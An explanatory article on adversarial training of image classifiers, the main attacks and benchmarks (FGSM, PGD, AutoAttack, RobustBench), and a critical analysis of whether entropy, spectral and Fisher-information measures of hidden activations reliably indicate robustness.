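# Adversarial training and activation-level measures of robustness

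## Attack success, adversarial training and hidden activations

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. An algorithm alters each training input, within a set limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered input. Researchers use the method mostly on image classifiers, and it is the most studied family of defences. Adversarial training also changes what the network computes in its hidden layers, the stages between the input and the answer. Several groups have tried to summarise that change in a single figure, such as an entropy, a count of features or a distance, hoping to use it to estimate how easily an attacker can fool the network.

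### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a network misclassifies it. The limit is called the attack budget, ε, and its meaning depends on how the size of a change is measured. If δ is the list of changes to an image's pixel values, its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value, max |δᵢ|, and its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²).

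The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow such different changes to an image that a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Most work on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Each image has 3,072 values, so shifting all of them by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is only 0.5. Spread evenly, that moves each value by little more than 2 steps, but the attacker could instead use it all to move one value halfway across the scale.

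*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large combined effect of many invisible changes to the way a network's units sum their inputs. A unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products, so a perturbation η of the input changes the sum by w·η. If the attacker gives every entry of η the size ε and the sign of the matching weight, every product increases the sum, and with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m the sum grows by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows in proportion to n.

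### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The same paper turned this account into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse on input x with correct label y. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only its signs, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On the MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, a standard network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

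Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. The extra steps pay. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one defended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and found that it classified 56.1% of the images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

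PGD, as people ordinarily ran it, was less reliable than hoped. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. In finite computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes none of the network's decisions. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which the attack fails although adversarial examples still exist.

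Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that stays the same when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had claimed for all but one. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the evaluation that researchers widely regard as most reliable.

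### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes the budget allows, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on whatever the attack finds.

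In each step of adversarial training, the algorithm draws a batch of images and runs PGD on each one from a random starting point, holding the weights fixed. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8. The algorithm then feeds the altered images through the network with their original labels, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower that loss. It has to attack each image afresh the next time it is drawn, because the network has changed since the last attack.

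Danskin's theorem guarantees that this procedure lowers the min-max objective when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact worst case, even though the gradient doesn't account for how the attacker will react to the new weights. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to generate training examples and on the size of the network. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

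### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Attack success rate leaves out the inputs that the network got wrong to begin with, and asks what share of the rest the attack turns into errors:

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

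Two networks can have the same attack success rate but different robust accuracies. If a network has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 54%, the attack flips 36 of the 90 images it gets right out of every 100, a success rate of 40%. If a second network has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 48%, the attack flips 32 of 80, which is also 40%. But the first network classifies six more attacked images correctly out of every 100.

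Two networks with the same robust accuracy can have different attack success rates. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods. PGD training and a variant that reuses gradients to save computation both reached 44.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy was 85.4% with PGD training and 75.2% with the variant. Their attack success rates work out to 48% and 41%. Those rates alone make the second network look more robust, but its rate is lower only because its clean accuracy is ten points lower. In the extreme case, a network gives every image the same label. On ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10% with or without an attack, so its attack success rate is zero.

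Papers also define attack success differently. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number generated. They count an attack as successful when it changes the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Papers that report a correlation between an internal measure and "attack success" can therefore be using different quantities, and part of the correlation may come from clean accuracy alone.

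### Costs, and the state of the benchmarks

The inner attack makes adversarial training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training iteration with the common 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary iteration. In Pan and Yao's measurements on CIFAR-10, training took 1,996 seconds with plain FGSM and 6,954 with PGD, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.3% and 44.3%, respectively. Better one-step methods have closed most of the accuracy gap. One of them, LIET, reached 50.0% robust accuracy in 2,605 seconds, while the best PGD variant reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds. But one-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness can collapse to nearly nothing partway through training while clean accuracy stays high.

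Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On MNIST, however, Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error on clean digits fall slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. On harder images, the loss is nearly universal. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the defended models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the most robust model on each track, the attack success rate calculated from its two accuracies, and the mean loss of clean accuracy over all models on that track. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

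| Track and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Attack success rate | Mean clean-accuracy loss on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% | 8.5 points |

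About half of the architecture matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 figures barely change.

Progress on the main CIFAR-10 track has slowed. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 44.04% on RobustBench, where an ordinarily trained network scores 0.00%. By late 2020 the leader had reached 65.87%. The current leader dates from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard in July 2026. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, describes progress as slow even on "toy" problems like this one and partly blames loose evaluation. Pan and Yao note that top entries train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which may resemble the test set closely enough to inflate the scores.

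Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 73.71%. They extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited resources, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the model. The team classed 727 of them as invalid based on those answers, because the picture had become ambiguous or showed a different class. The human study is tiny, but it suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 is not always a small change and that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

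### Hidden layers, activations and entropy

A network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A hidden unit's output for a given input is called its activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

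Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

With two outcomes at 50% each, H is 1 bit. At 80% and 20% it is 0.72 bits, and when one outcome is certain it is 0. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to a network's class probabilities, which gives the output entropy. A network with low output entropy is confident but may still be wrong. The fooled MNIST network above was wrong on most of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

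The entropy formula needs non-negative numbers that sum to one. Activations generally do not sum to one, and some are negative, so anyone who wants the entropy of a hidden layer must first decide what to use as the probabilities. The scale of the activations also causes problems. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, networks with unbounded activations ended up with very large ones, which made the perturbation negligible. If a measure depends on the overall size of the activations, a change like that can be mistaken for robustness.

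Measures also differ in what they describe. Some describe a network on clean data, such as the average number of features a layer uses over a thousand ordinary photographs. Such an average may rank networks by robustness, but it cannot identify which photographs an attack will succeed on. Other measures describe the response to one input, such as how evenly a single image spreads activation over a layer's units. Displacement measures how far an attack moves an image's hidden representation relative to the typical distance between clean images, so computing it requires running an attack.

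### Reasons to measure activations

One advantage of activation-level measures is that they can take less computation than attacks. An image that survives all of AutoAttack has gone through up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries, while a single pass through the network yields every activation for a clean image. The saving shrinks if the measure needs extra tools, such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into features. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, already runs screening checks before its attacks to make evaluation more efficient.

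Another possible advantage of activation-level measures is independence from the attack. In Pan and Yao's results, the ranking of two training methods reversed when the attack changed. A one-step method called SSAT beat PGD training by 51.5% to 46.3% under 50-step PGD, but lost by 38.3% to 44.3% under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) concludes more generally that a robustness guarantee may be invalid if the attacks behind it are flawed. Displacement still depends on the attack. A measure taken from clean activations would not depend on one in use, but researchers would first have to check it against strong attacks, including adaptive ones designed with the defence in mind.

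The last reason is to explain why some defences work and others fail. All four leading models in the table use MeanSparse, which makes a network's features sparser after training. RobustBench also lists a 2019 defence that restricts the network's hidden space, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 0.28%. Both defences act on the hidden layers. Robust accuracy shows which one withstood the attack, but not what it changed inside the network that the other didn't.

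## Entropy computed from raw activation values

*Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (Sperl and Böttinger, 2020) reports that the entropy of a small digit classifier's activations fell during adversarial training, along with the success rate of attacks. But activations are not probabilities, and the entropy formula gives strange results when applied to their raw values.

### Network entropy and transition entropy

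Suppose layer i has Nᵢ units, with activations h₁, h₂ and so on for a given input. The raw activation entropy of the layer is the sum

Sᵢ = −Σⱼ hⱼ log hⱼ

where a silent unit, with h = 0, adds nothing. Sperl and Böttinger build two quantities from sums like this. The network entropy E_N divides each layer's sum by its number of units and averages the results over all M layers:

E_N = (1/M) Σᵢ Sᵢ/Nᵢ

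The transition entropy E_T leaves out the division and averages the drop from each layer to the next:

E_T = (1/(M − 1)) · [(S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₃) + … + (S_{M−1} − S_M)]

The published formula has p(hⱼ) in place of hⱼ, but the paper gives no rule for turning an activation into a probability. The most direct reading is p(h) = h. If the paper's code normalised the activations first, it computed a different quantity.

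Sperl and Böttinger introduced E_T to describe how information flows through the network, yet the layers in the middle have no effect on it. Every sum except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

E_T = (S₁ − S_M)/(M − 1)

If four layers have sums of 50, 20, 30 and 2, the drops are 30, −10 and 28, which average 16. The average stays 16 if the 20 and the 30 are replaced with any other numbers.

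Even the last layer has little effect on E_T in a classifier with a softmax output. Its outputs are real probabilities, so S_M is the ordinary output entropy, which is at most about 2.3 for ten classes with natural logarithms. LeNet-5, the network in the experiment, has at least five layers, so its output layer can shift E_T by no more than about 0.6. Any larger change must come from the first layer, which has thousands of activations.

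Sperl and Böttinger did not divide by Nᵢ because they thought adversarial training might switch off some neurons by pushing weights towards zero, and that normalising would hide this. But Nᵢ is constant during training, so dividing by it only shrinks every value for a layer by the same factor. The division does affect comparisons between layers, because in E_N the ten units of the output layer together count as much as the thousands in the first.

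### The LeNet-5 observation

LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network for recognising digits. Sperl and Böttinger took a copy that classified 99.05% of the MNIST test images correctly and trained it adversarially for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They generated the training examples with PGD, according to Sperl's later dissertation, *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023). After every five epochs, they computed E_N and E_T and attacked the network using FGSM with ε = 0.3. As the attack success rate fell, E_N fell and E_T rose. E_N had already dropped after the first five epochs.

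The paper calls the correlation between E_N and attack success strong, but it shows curves without giving a coefficient. The roughly 40 measurements also come from a single run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. One sentence mistakenly describes a negative correlation between E_T and robustness. E_T rose as the network became more robust, so it correlates positively with robustness and negatively with attack success. Sperl and Böttinger use the correct direction when they later design entropic retraining, which rewards the network for raising E_T.

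FGSM is also a weak test. On the same network before adversarial training, it succeeded on 79.56% of the images, while PGD succeeded on 99.92%. The curves for adversarial training include only FGSM, so they do not show whether E_N would have followed the success rate of a stronger attack.

Sperl and Böttinger interpret the fall in E_N as a loss of information, which agrees with earlier work that measured information in other ways. That interpretation depends on E_N behaving like an entropy.

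### What the raw sum measures

With natural logarithms, a layer with activations of 0.1 and 0.2 has a raw activation entropy of 0.55. A layer with activations of 1 and 2 has a raw activation entropy of −1.39, even though Shannon entropy is never negative. The two values differ although the second unit is twice as active as the first in both layers. Dividing each activation by the layer's total gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3 in both cases, and the Shannon entropy of those shares is 0.64.

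A little algebra separates the two things that the raw sum mixes. If A is the layer's total activation and H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, then

S = A · (H − log A)

When A is 1, S equals H. For any other total, S depends on how large the activations are as well as how evenly they are spread, and it is negative when log A exceeds H.

The curve for a single unit shows why this makes E_N hard to interpret:

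| Activation h | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −h log h | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0 | −1.39 | −23.03 |

A unit's contribution peaks at h = 1/e, about 0.37, and falls as h increases further. One unit with an activation of 10 cancels out 62 units at the peak.

So E_N can fall either because activations shrink or because they grow. Suppose 100 units each have an activation of 0.1, which gives an average contribution of 0.23. If 59 of them drop to zero, the average falls to 0.09 and total activation falls by more than half. If all 100 instead rise to 0.9, the average also falls to 0.09, but total activation grows ninefold. Only the first case fits the idea of a network that forgets features it should not rely on.

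Either explanation could account for the fall on LeNet-5. A plot of typical activation sizes over the same 200 epochs would help distinguish between them. Sperl's dissertation plots activation values for entropic retraining and normal training, but for adversarial training it plots only attack success, E_N and E_T.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

In a ReLU network, the size of the activations can change without affecting the network's output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how to rescale one hidden unit by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. Because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z), the unit's activation is multiplied by α, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels this factor exactly. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that max-pooling,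 which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations, preserves this property.

Applying the rule with α = 10 to both units of the layer above changes their activations from 0.1 and 0.2 to 1 and 2. The network's output stays the same for every input, and so do its gradients with respect to the input. FGSM and PGD therefore find the same adversarial examples and succeed equally often, up to rounding error. The raw sum, however, falls from 0.55 to −1.39. Other choices of α can give any value up to about 0.70, the maximum when the two activations are 1/3 and 2/3 of their total.

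E_T is no safer. Rescaling the first layer changes S₁ and leaves the softmax output alone, so E_T moves while the function stays fixed.

The same symmetry undermined measures of how flat the loss is around a network's weights, which researchers had used to try to explain why some networks generalise well. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) traces this problem with rescaling to 2017 work by Dinh and colleagues. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) responded by looking for quantities that keep the same value under every such rescaling. An activation-level measure of robustness should also keep its value under rescaling, because attack success is automatically unchanged by it.

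E_N could still track robustness within a single training run, because an optimiser does not rescale layers arbitrarily and the scale may drift in a regular way. It is much less reliable for comparing separately trained networks. The rescaling is exact only for ReLU and similar activation functions, and Sperl and Böttinger do not name the one used in their LeNet-5. A tanh network could not be rescaled in this way, because tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

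But about half of tanh's possible outputs are negative, the logarithm of a negative number is not a real number, and the paper has no rule for negative activations. The result depends on the rule chosen. For activations of −0.2 and 0.1, setting negative values to zero gives a sum of 0.23, taking absolute values gives 0.55 and squaring gives 0.17. The same problem arises with the linear output layers that Sperl tested in the dissertation, because their scores can be negative and need not sum to one.

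### Normalising within a layer

The simplest fix is to divide each activation by the layer's total and take the Shannon entropy of the shares. The result ranges from 0, when one unit has all the activation, to log N, when all N units are equally active. Multiplying every activation in the layer by the same constant doesn't change the result.

Multiplying one unit's activation by a constant changes the entropy. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes the rescaling symmetry for individual neurons, each of which can have its own factor. For example, if activations of 1 and 2 become 10 and 2, the entropy of the shares drops from 0.64 to 0.45 while the network's function stays the same. Dividing each neuron's activation by its own average over a dataset before computing the shares would remove this dependence. In a convolutional layer, the average would be taken over a whole channel,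 because all positions in a channel share their weights.

Entropy computed from each activation's share of the layer's total doesn't reflect the size of that total, so a layer that responds strongly to an image and one that barely responds can have the same entropy. This method still needs a rule for negative values.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) avoids negative values by applying softmax to a layer's activations before computing the Shannon entropy. The paper studies single perturbations that fool a network on many different images, and treats higher layer entropy as a sign of ambiguity. Because softmax depends on the differences between activations, the entropy changes with their scale. For example, activations of 0.1 and 0.2 give an entropy of 0.69, while activations of 1 and 2 give 0.58.

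Softmax also gives a share to units with zero activation. In a layer of 1,000 units where one has an activation of 1 and the rest are at zero, dividing each activation by the total gives an entropy of 0, because one unit has the entire total. Softmax assigns that unit only 0.27% of the total and gives an entropy of 6.907, just below the maximum of 6.908.

### Histograms over many inputs

Another approach is to record one neuron's activations over many images, divide the range of values into bins, and count the images in each bin. The fraction of images in each bin is a real probability, and the Shannon entropy of these probabilities measures how much the neuron's response varies across the dataset. This method also works with negative activations.

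The entropy depends on the width of the bins. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, bins of width 0.1 give an entropy of log 10, or 2.30. Halving the width adds log 2, about 0.69, without any change in the neuron. At the original width, multiplying the activations by 10 spreads them over 100 bins instead of 10 and raises the entropy to 4.61. With fixed-width bins, a network can therefore appear to gain information just because its activations have grown.

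Stretching the bins from the neuron's smallest value to its largest removes the dependence on scale but makes the entropy sensitive to outliers. With 50 bins, the neuron with evenly spread activations has an entropy of 3.91. If one image in a very large set produces an activation of 10, the bins become ten times wider, nearly all the other images fall into five of them, and the entropy drops to about 1.61.

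*When Shallow Wins* (2026), which studies latent reasoning rather than adversarial attacks, uses 50 bins of this kind but pools a whole layer's activations into one histogram, sampling 10,000 values if there are more. The pooled entropy can be above zero even when no neuron responds to the input. If one neuron's activation is always 0 and another's is always 1, each has zero entropy on its own, but their pooled histogram has an entropy of log 2.

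Histograms of single neurons don't capture the relations between neurons, so they count two identical neurons twice even though the second adds no information. The joint entropy of the layer would correct for this, but computing it needs a count for every combination of bins, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) examined the easiest case, in which each neuron has only two possible values. With datasets the size of MNIST, the plain counting estimate was reliable only for layers of up to ten neurons, or at most 1,024 possible states.

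*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) used binning on adversarially trained networks. It trained fully connected tanh networks on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples, with perturbation budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Every 250 epochs, it sorted the activations of the 20 units in the last hidden layer into 30 bins to estimate their mutual information with the input. Tanh limits the range of activations, so runaway growth in their scale is less of a concern than in a ReLU network.

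Thirty bins for each of 20 units give about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible states, which is a concern. Unless the activations cluster in a few of these states, almost every image ends up in its own, and the entropy estimate approaches the logarithm of the number of images regardless of what the network has learned. The paper repeated its experiments with two estimators that do not use bins, which is a sensible check. Its largest perturbation budget, an FGSM step of 1.0, is of little use as a model of small perturbations because it drives nearly every pixel to black or white when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

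### Entropy of the covariance spectrum

The third repair looks at directions in the layer instead of single neurons. Record the layer's activations over many images, subtract each neuron's average and compute the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each neuron and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the spectral entropy is

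H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) divides this entropy by log d, where d is the number of neurons, so the result runs from 0 to 1. It also requires more inputs than neurons, since a smaller sample cannot show variation in every direction. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026) uses the uncentred version of the matrix and takes the exponential of the entropy instead, which gives the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use. For example, two directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 2, and two with variances of 9 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.38.

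Some authors use singular values instead of eigenvalues. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the shares are more even. For example, variances of 9 and 1 give singular values in the ratio 3 to 1, which raises the effective rank to 1.75. Figures from papers that make different choices are not comparable.

Scaling the whole layer does not change the spectral entropy, but scaling one neuron can change it drastically. For example, two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 increases its variance by a factor of 100 and lowers the effective rank to 1.06. The table shows how the measures behave when a ReLU network is rescaled in a way that preserves its function.

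| Measure | Scaling a whole layer | Scaling one neuron | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum of −h log h | Changes | Changes | Whether a fall comes from silence or growth |
| Entropy of shares in a layer | No change | Changes | Total activation |
| Entropy after softmax | Changes | Changes | Activation common to all units |
| Histogram per neuron, fixed bin width | Changes | Changes | Relations between neurons |
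| Histogram per neuron, bins fitted to range | No change | No change | Relations between neurons, absolute size |
| Covariance spectrum | No change | Changes | Average activations, non-linear relations |

Only the per-neuron histogram with fitted bins fully passes the rescaling test. The covariance spectrum would also pass if every neuron were first scaled to unit variance, but a neuron that barely responds would then count as much as one that responds strongly. None of the measures uses the class labels, so a change that helps the classifier can have the same effect on them as one that doesn't.

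### The spectrum after adversarial training

Recent work on adversarially trained networks has used the covariance spectrum more directly than the other repairs. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) examined the 512 units of the last hidden layer in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. After standard training, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the variance. More than 12 were needed after training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered inputs against stability under attack. The researchers concluded that adversarial training makes a network use more dimensions. A higher count of directions suggests that the variance is spread more widely, although the count is not itself an entropy.

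This is consistent with the fall in E_N on LeNet-5, because the entropy of a spectrum and the raw sum measure different things, and the first can rise while the second falls. However, it is evidence against the idea that robust networks have lower entropy in every sense.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, link robustness to an increasingly concentrated spectrum. They trained fully connected networks one layer at a time, without adversarial examples, using a loss that draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Spectral entropy fell from layer to layer, and they credit the resulting low-dimensional representation for the network's resistance to attack. They tested robustness with FGSM, which gives weaker evidence than PGD or AutoAttack would.

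The two results come from different architectures, training methods and layers, and any of these differences could explain why the results point in opposite directions. Activation scale could also affect the ResNet result, but not in the same way as in the networks of Ren and colleagues, which use tanh, a bounded function. Whatever the cause, high or low spectral entropy does not by itself identify a robust network.

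Effective rank is also computed on weights, where it measures a different property than it does in activations. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adversarial training lowers the effective rank of weight matrices. Low-rank weights limit the directions a layer can use, but they do not determine how evenly a dataset spreads over those directions, so they can occur alongside a broader spectrum in the activations.

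*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral entropy during adversarial training to choose which blocks of an initially narrow ResNet-18 to widen. At intervals, the algorithm attacks a batch of CIFAR-10 images with PGD, computes the effective rank of each block's output from its singular values, and divides it by the block's internal width. It then adds units to the block with the highest ratio.

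The full method reached 56.94% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 51.70% for ordinary adversarial training. Most of that gain came from a separate technique that smooths the loss around the weights, which reached 56.05% without any growth. Adding growth in a fixed order, without using entropy, raised accuracy to 56.52%. Choosing blocks by their spectral entropy added the remaining 0.42 points, though the final network also had 21% fewer parameters than the standard one. The entropy score compares blocks within one network at one moment, so even a larger gain would not show that it can rank different networks by robustness.

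## Information a layer carries about its input

A layer can have high entropy and still carry no information about its input. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever image the network receives. Its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued unit, but its output reveals nothing about the image. Entropy measures how widely the activations spread, whereas information about the input measures how well someone could use the activations to tell images apart.

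Researchers measure the information a layer carries about its input using Fisher information and mutual information. Fisher information measures how well the layer's activations distinguish an image from a slightly altered copy, while mutual information measures how much they reveal about which image in a dataset the network was given. Both are easiest to interpret when the activations contain some noise. Ordinary networks have none, so researchers have to add it, and the result depends on how much they add.

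### Fisher information as local sensitivity

Let f(x) be a layer's activations for input x, and suppose that independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² disturbs each of them. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates of change: its entry in row i and column j is the change in activation i per unit change in input value j. The Fisher information of the noisy representation is

F(x) = JᵀJ / σ²

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) uses this matrix to quantify how well an ideal observer of the layer could detect a small change δ to the image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, makes the connection:

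KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ = ‖Jδ‖² / (2σ²)

With unit noise, a perturbation of length 0.1 in a direction with gain 3 moves the activations by 0.3, three times as far as the input, and gives a divergence of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. In a direction with gain 1, the same perturbation moves the activations by 0.1 and gives a divergence of 0.005, one ninth as large.

A network can withstand a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack, because an attacker can choose the direction with the largest gain, while random noise spreads over all directions. If an image has 3,072 values and the layer responds to only one direction, with gain 3, the worst perturbation of length 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.045. A random perturbation of the same length gives about 0.000015 on average.

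The size of F depends on σ, and it also changes when ReLU units are rescaled in a way that preserves the network's function. Feather and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the ratio of each network's sensitivity to one distortion to its sensitivity to another. Any constant that multiplies the whole matrix cancels from this ratio.

### Sensitivity and the decision margin

An attack succeeds when it moves the representation across a decision boundary. A small perturbation of length ε moves the representation by at most about gε, where g is the layer's largest gain. If the clean representation lies at distance m from the nearest boundary, the perturbation must therefore have a length of at least about m/g. When m is 0.2, this minimum is about 0.067 for a gain of 3 and 0.2 for a gain of 1, so the less sensitive layer is harder to attack.

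This argument assumes that the margin does not shrink along with the gain. If the gain falls from 3 to 1 and the margin falls from 0.2 to 0.067, the attacker needs the same budget as before. In the extreme case, a layer that responds identically to every image has zero Fisher information, but the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) varied the sensitivity directly by training eight LeNets on MNIST for each of several target sizes of the Jacobian from input to output. An iterative gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3 succeeded more often when the Jacobian was larger. This is better evidence than a correlation among networks that differ in many ways, although it concerns the output rather than a hidden layer.

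*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with three forms of adversarial training and found that robust accuracy and the stability of hidden representations can rank the same defences in opposite ways. Differences in margin could produce such a reversal.

Computing Fisher information from the class probabilities instead of the hidden activations does not solve the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose the largest eigenvalue of this Fisher information matrix, averaged over images, as a robustness measure that needs no attack. They report a strong correlation with vulnerability on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the score difference, where p is the probability of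 one class. For a score difference of 2, p(1 − p) is 0.105. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes none of the network's decisions. It makes the squared gradient 100 times larger but reduces p(1 − p) to about two billionths, so the eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 500,000 and the network looks far more robust.

### Sensitivity after adversarial training

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) made the most direct measurement in a hidden layer, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the Jacobian of the last hidden layer at 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training substantially lowered the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how much the layer amplifies small input changes along a set of perpendicular directions. The attacks' perturbations also aligned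 strongly with the directions of greatest amplification.

Fisher information describes a network's sensitivity only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of an image, so it may not be accurate across a whole attack budget. Roth and colleagues found that this local description is much more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which stayed close to linear out to the budget used in training. In the standard network, the most that a small input change could be amplified rose as the input moved away from the image. Comparing networks only at the clean image can therefore understate how sensitive a standard network is to an attack.

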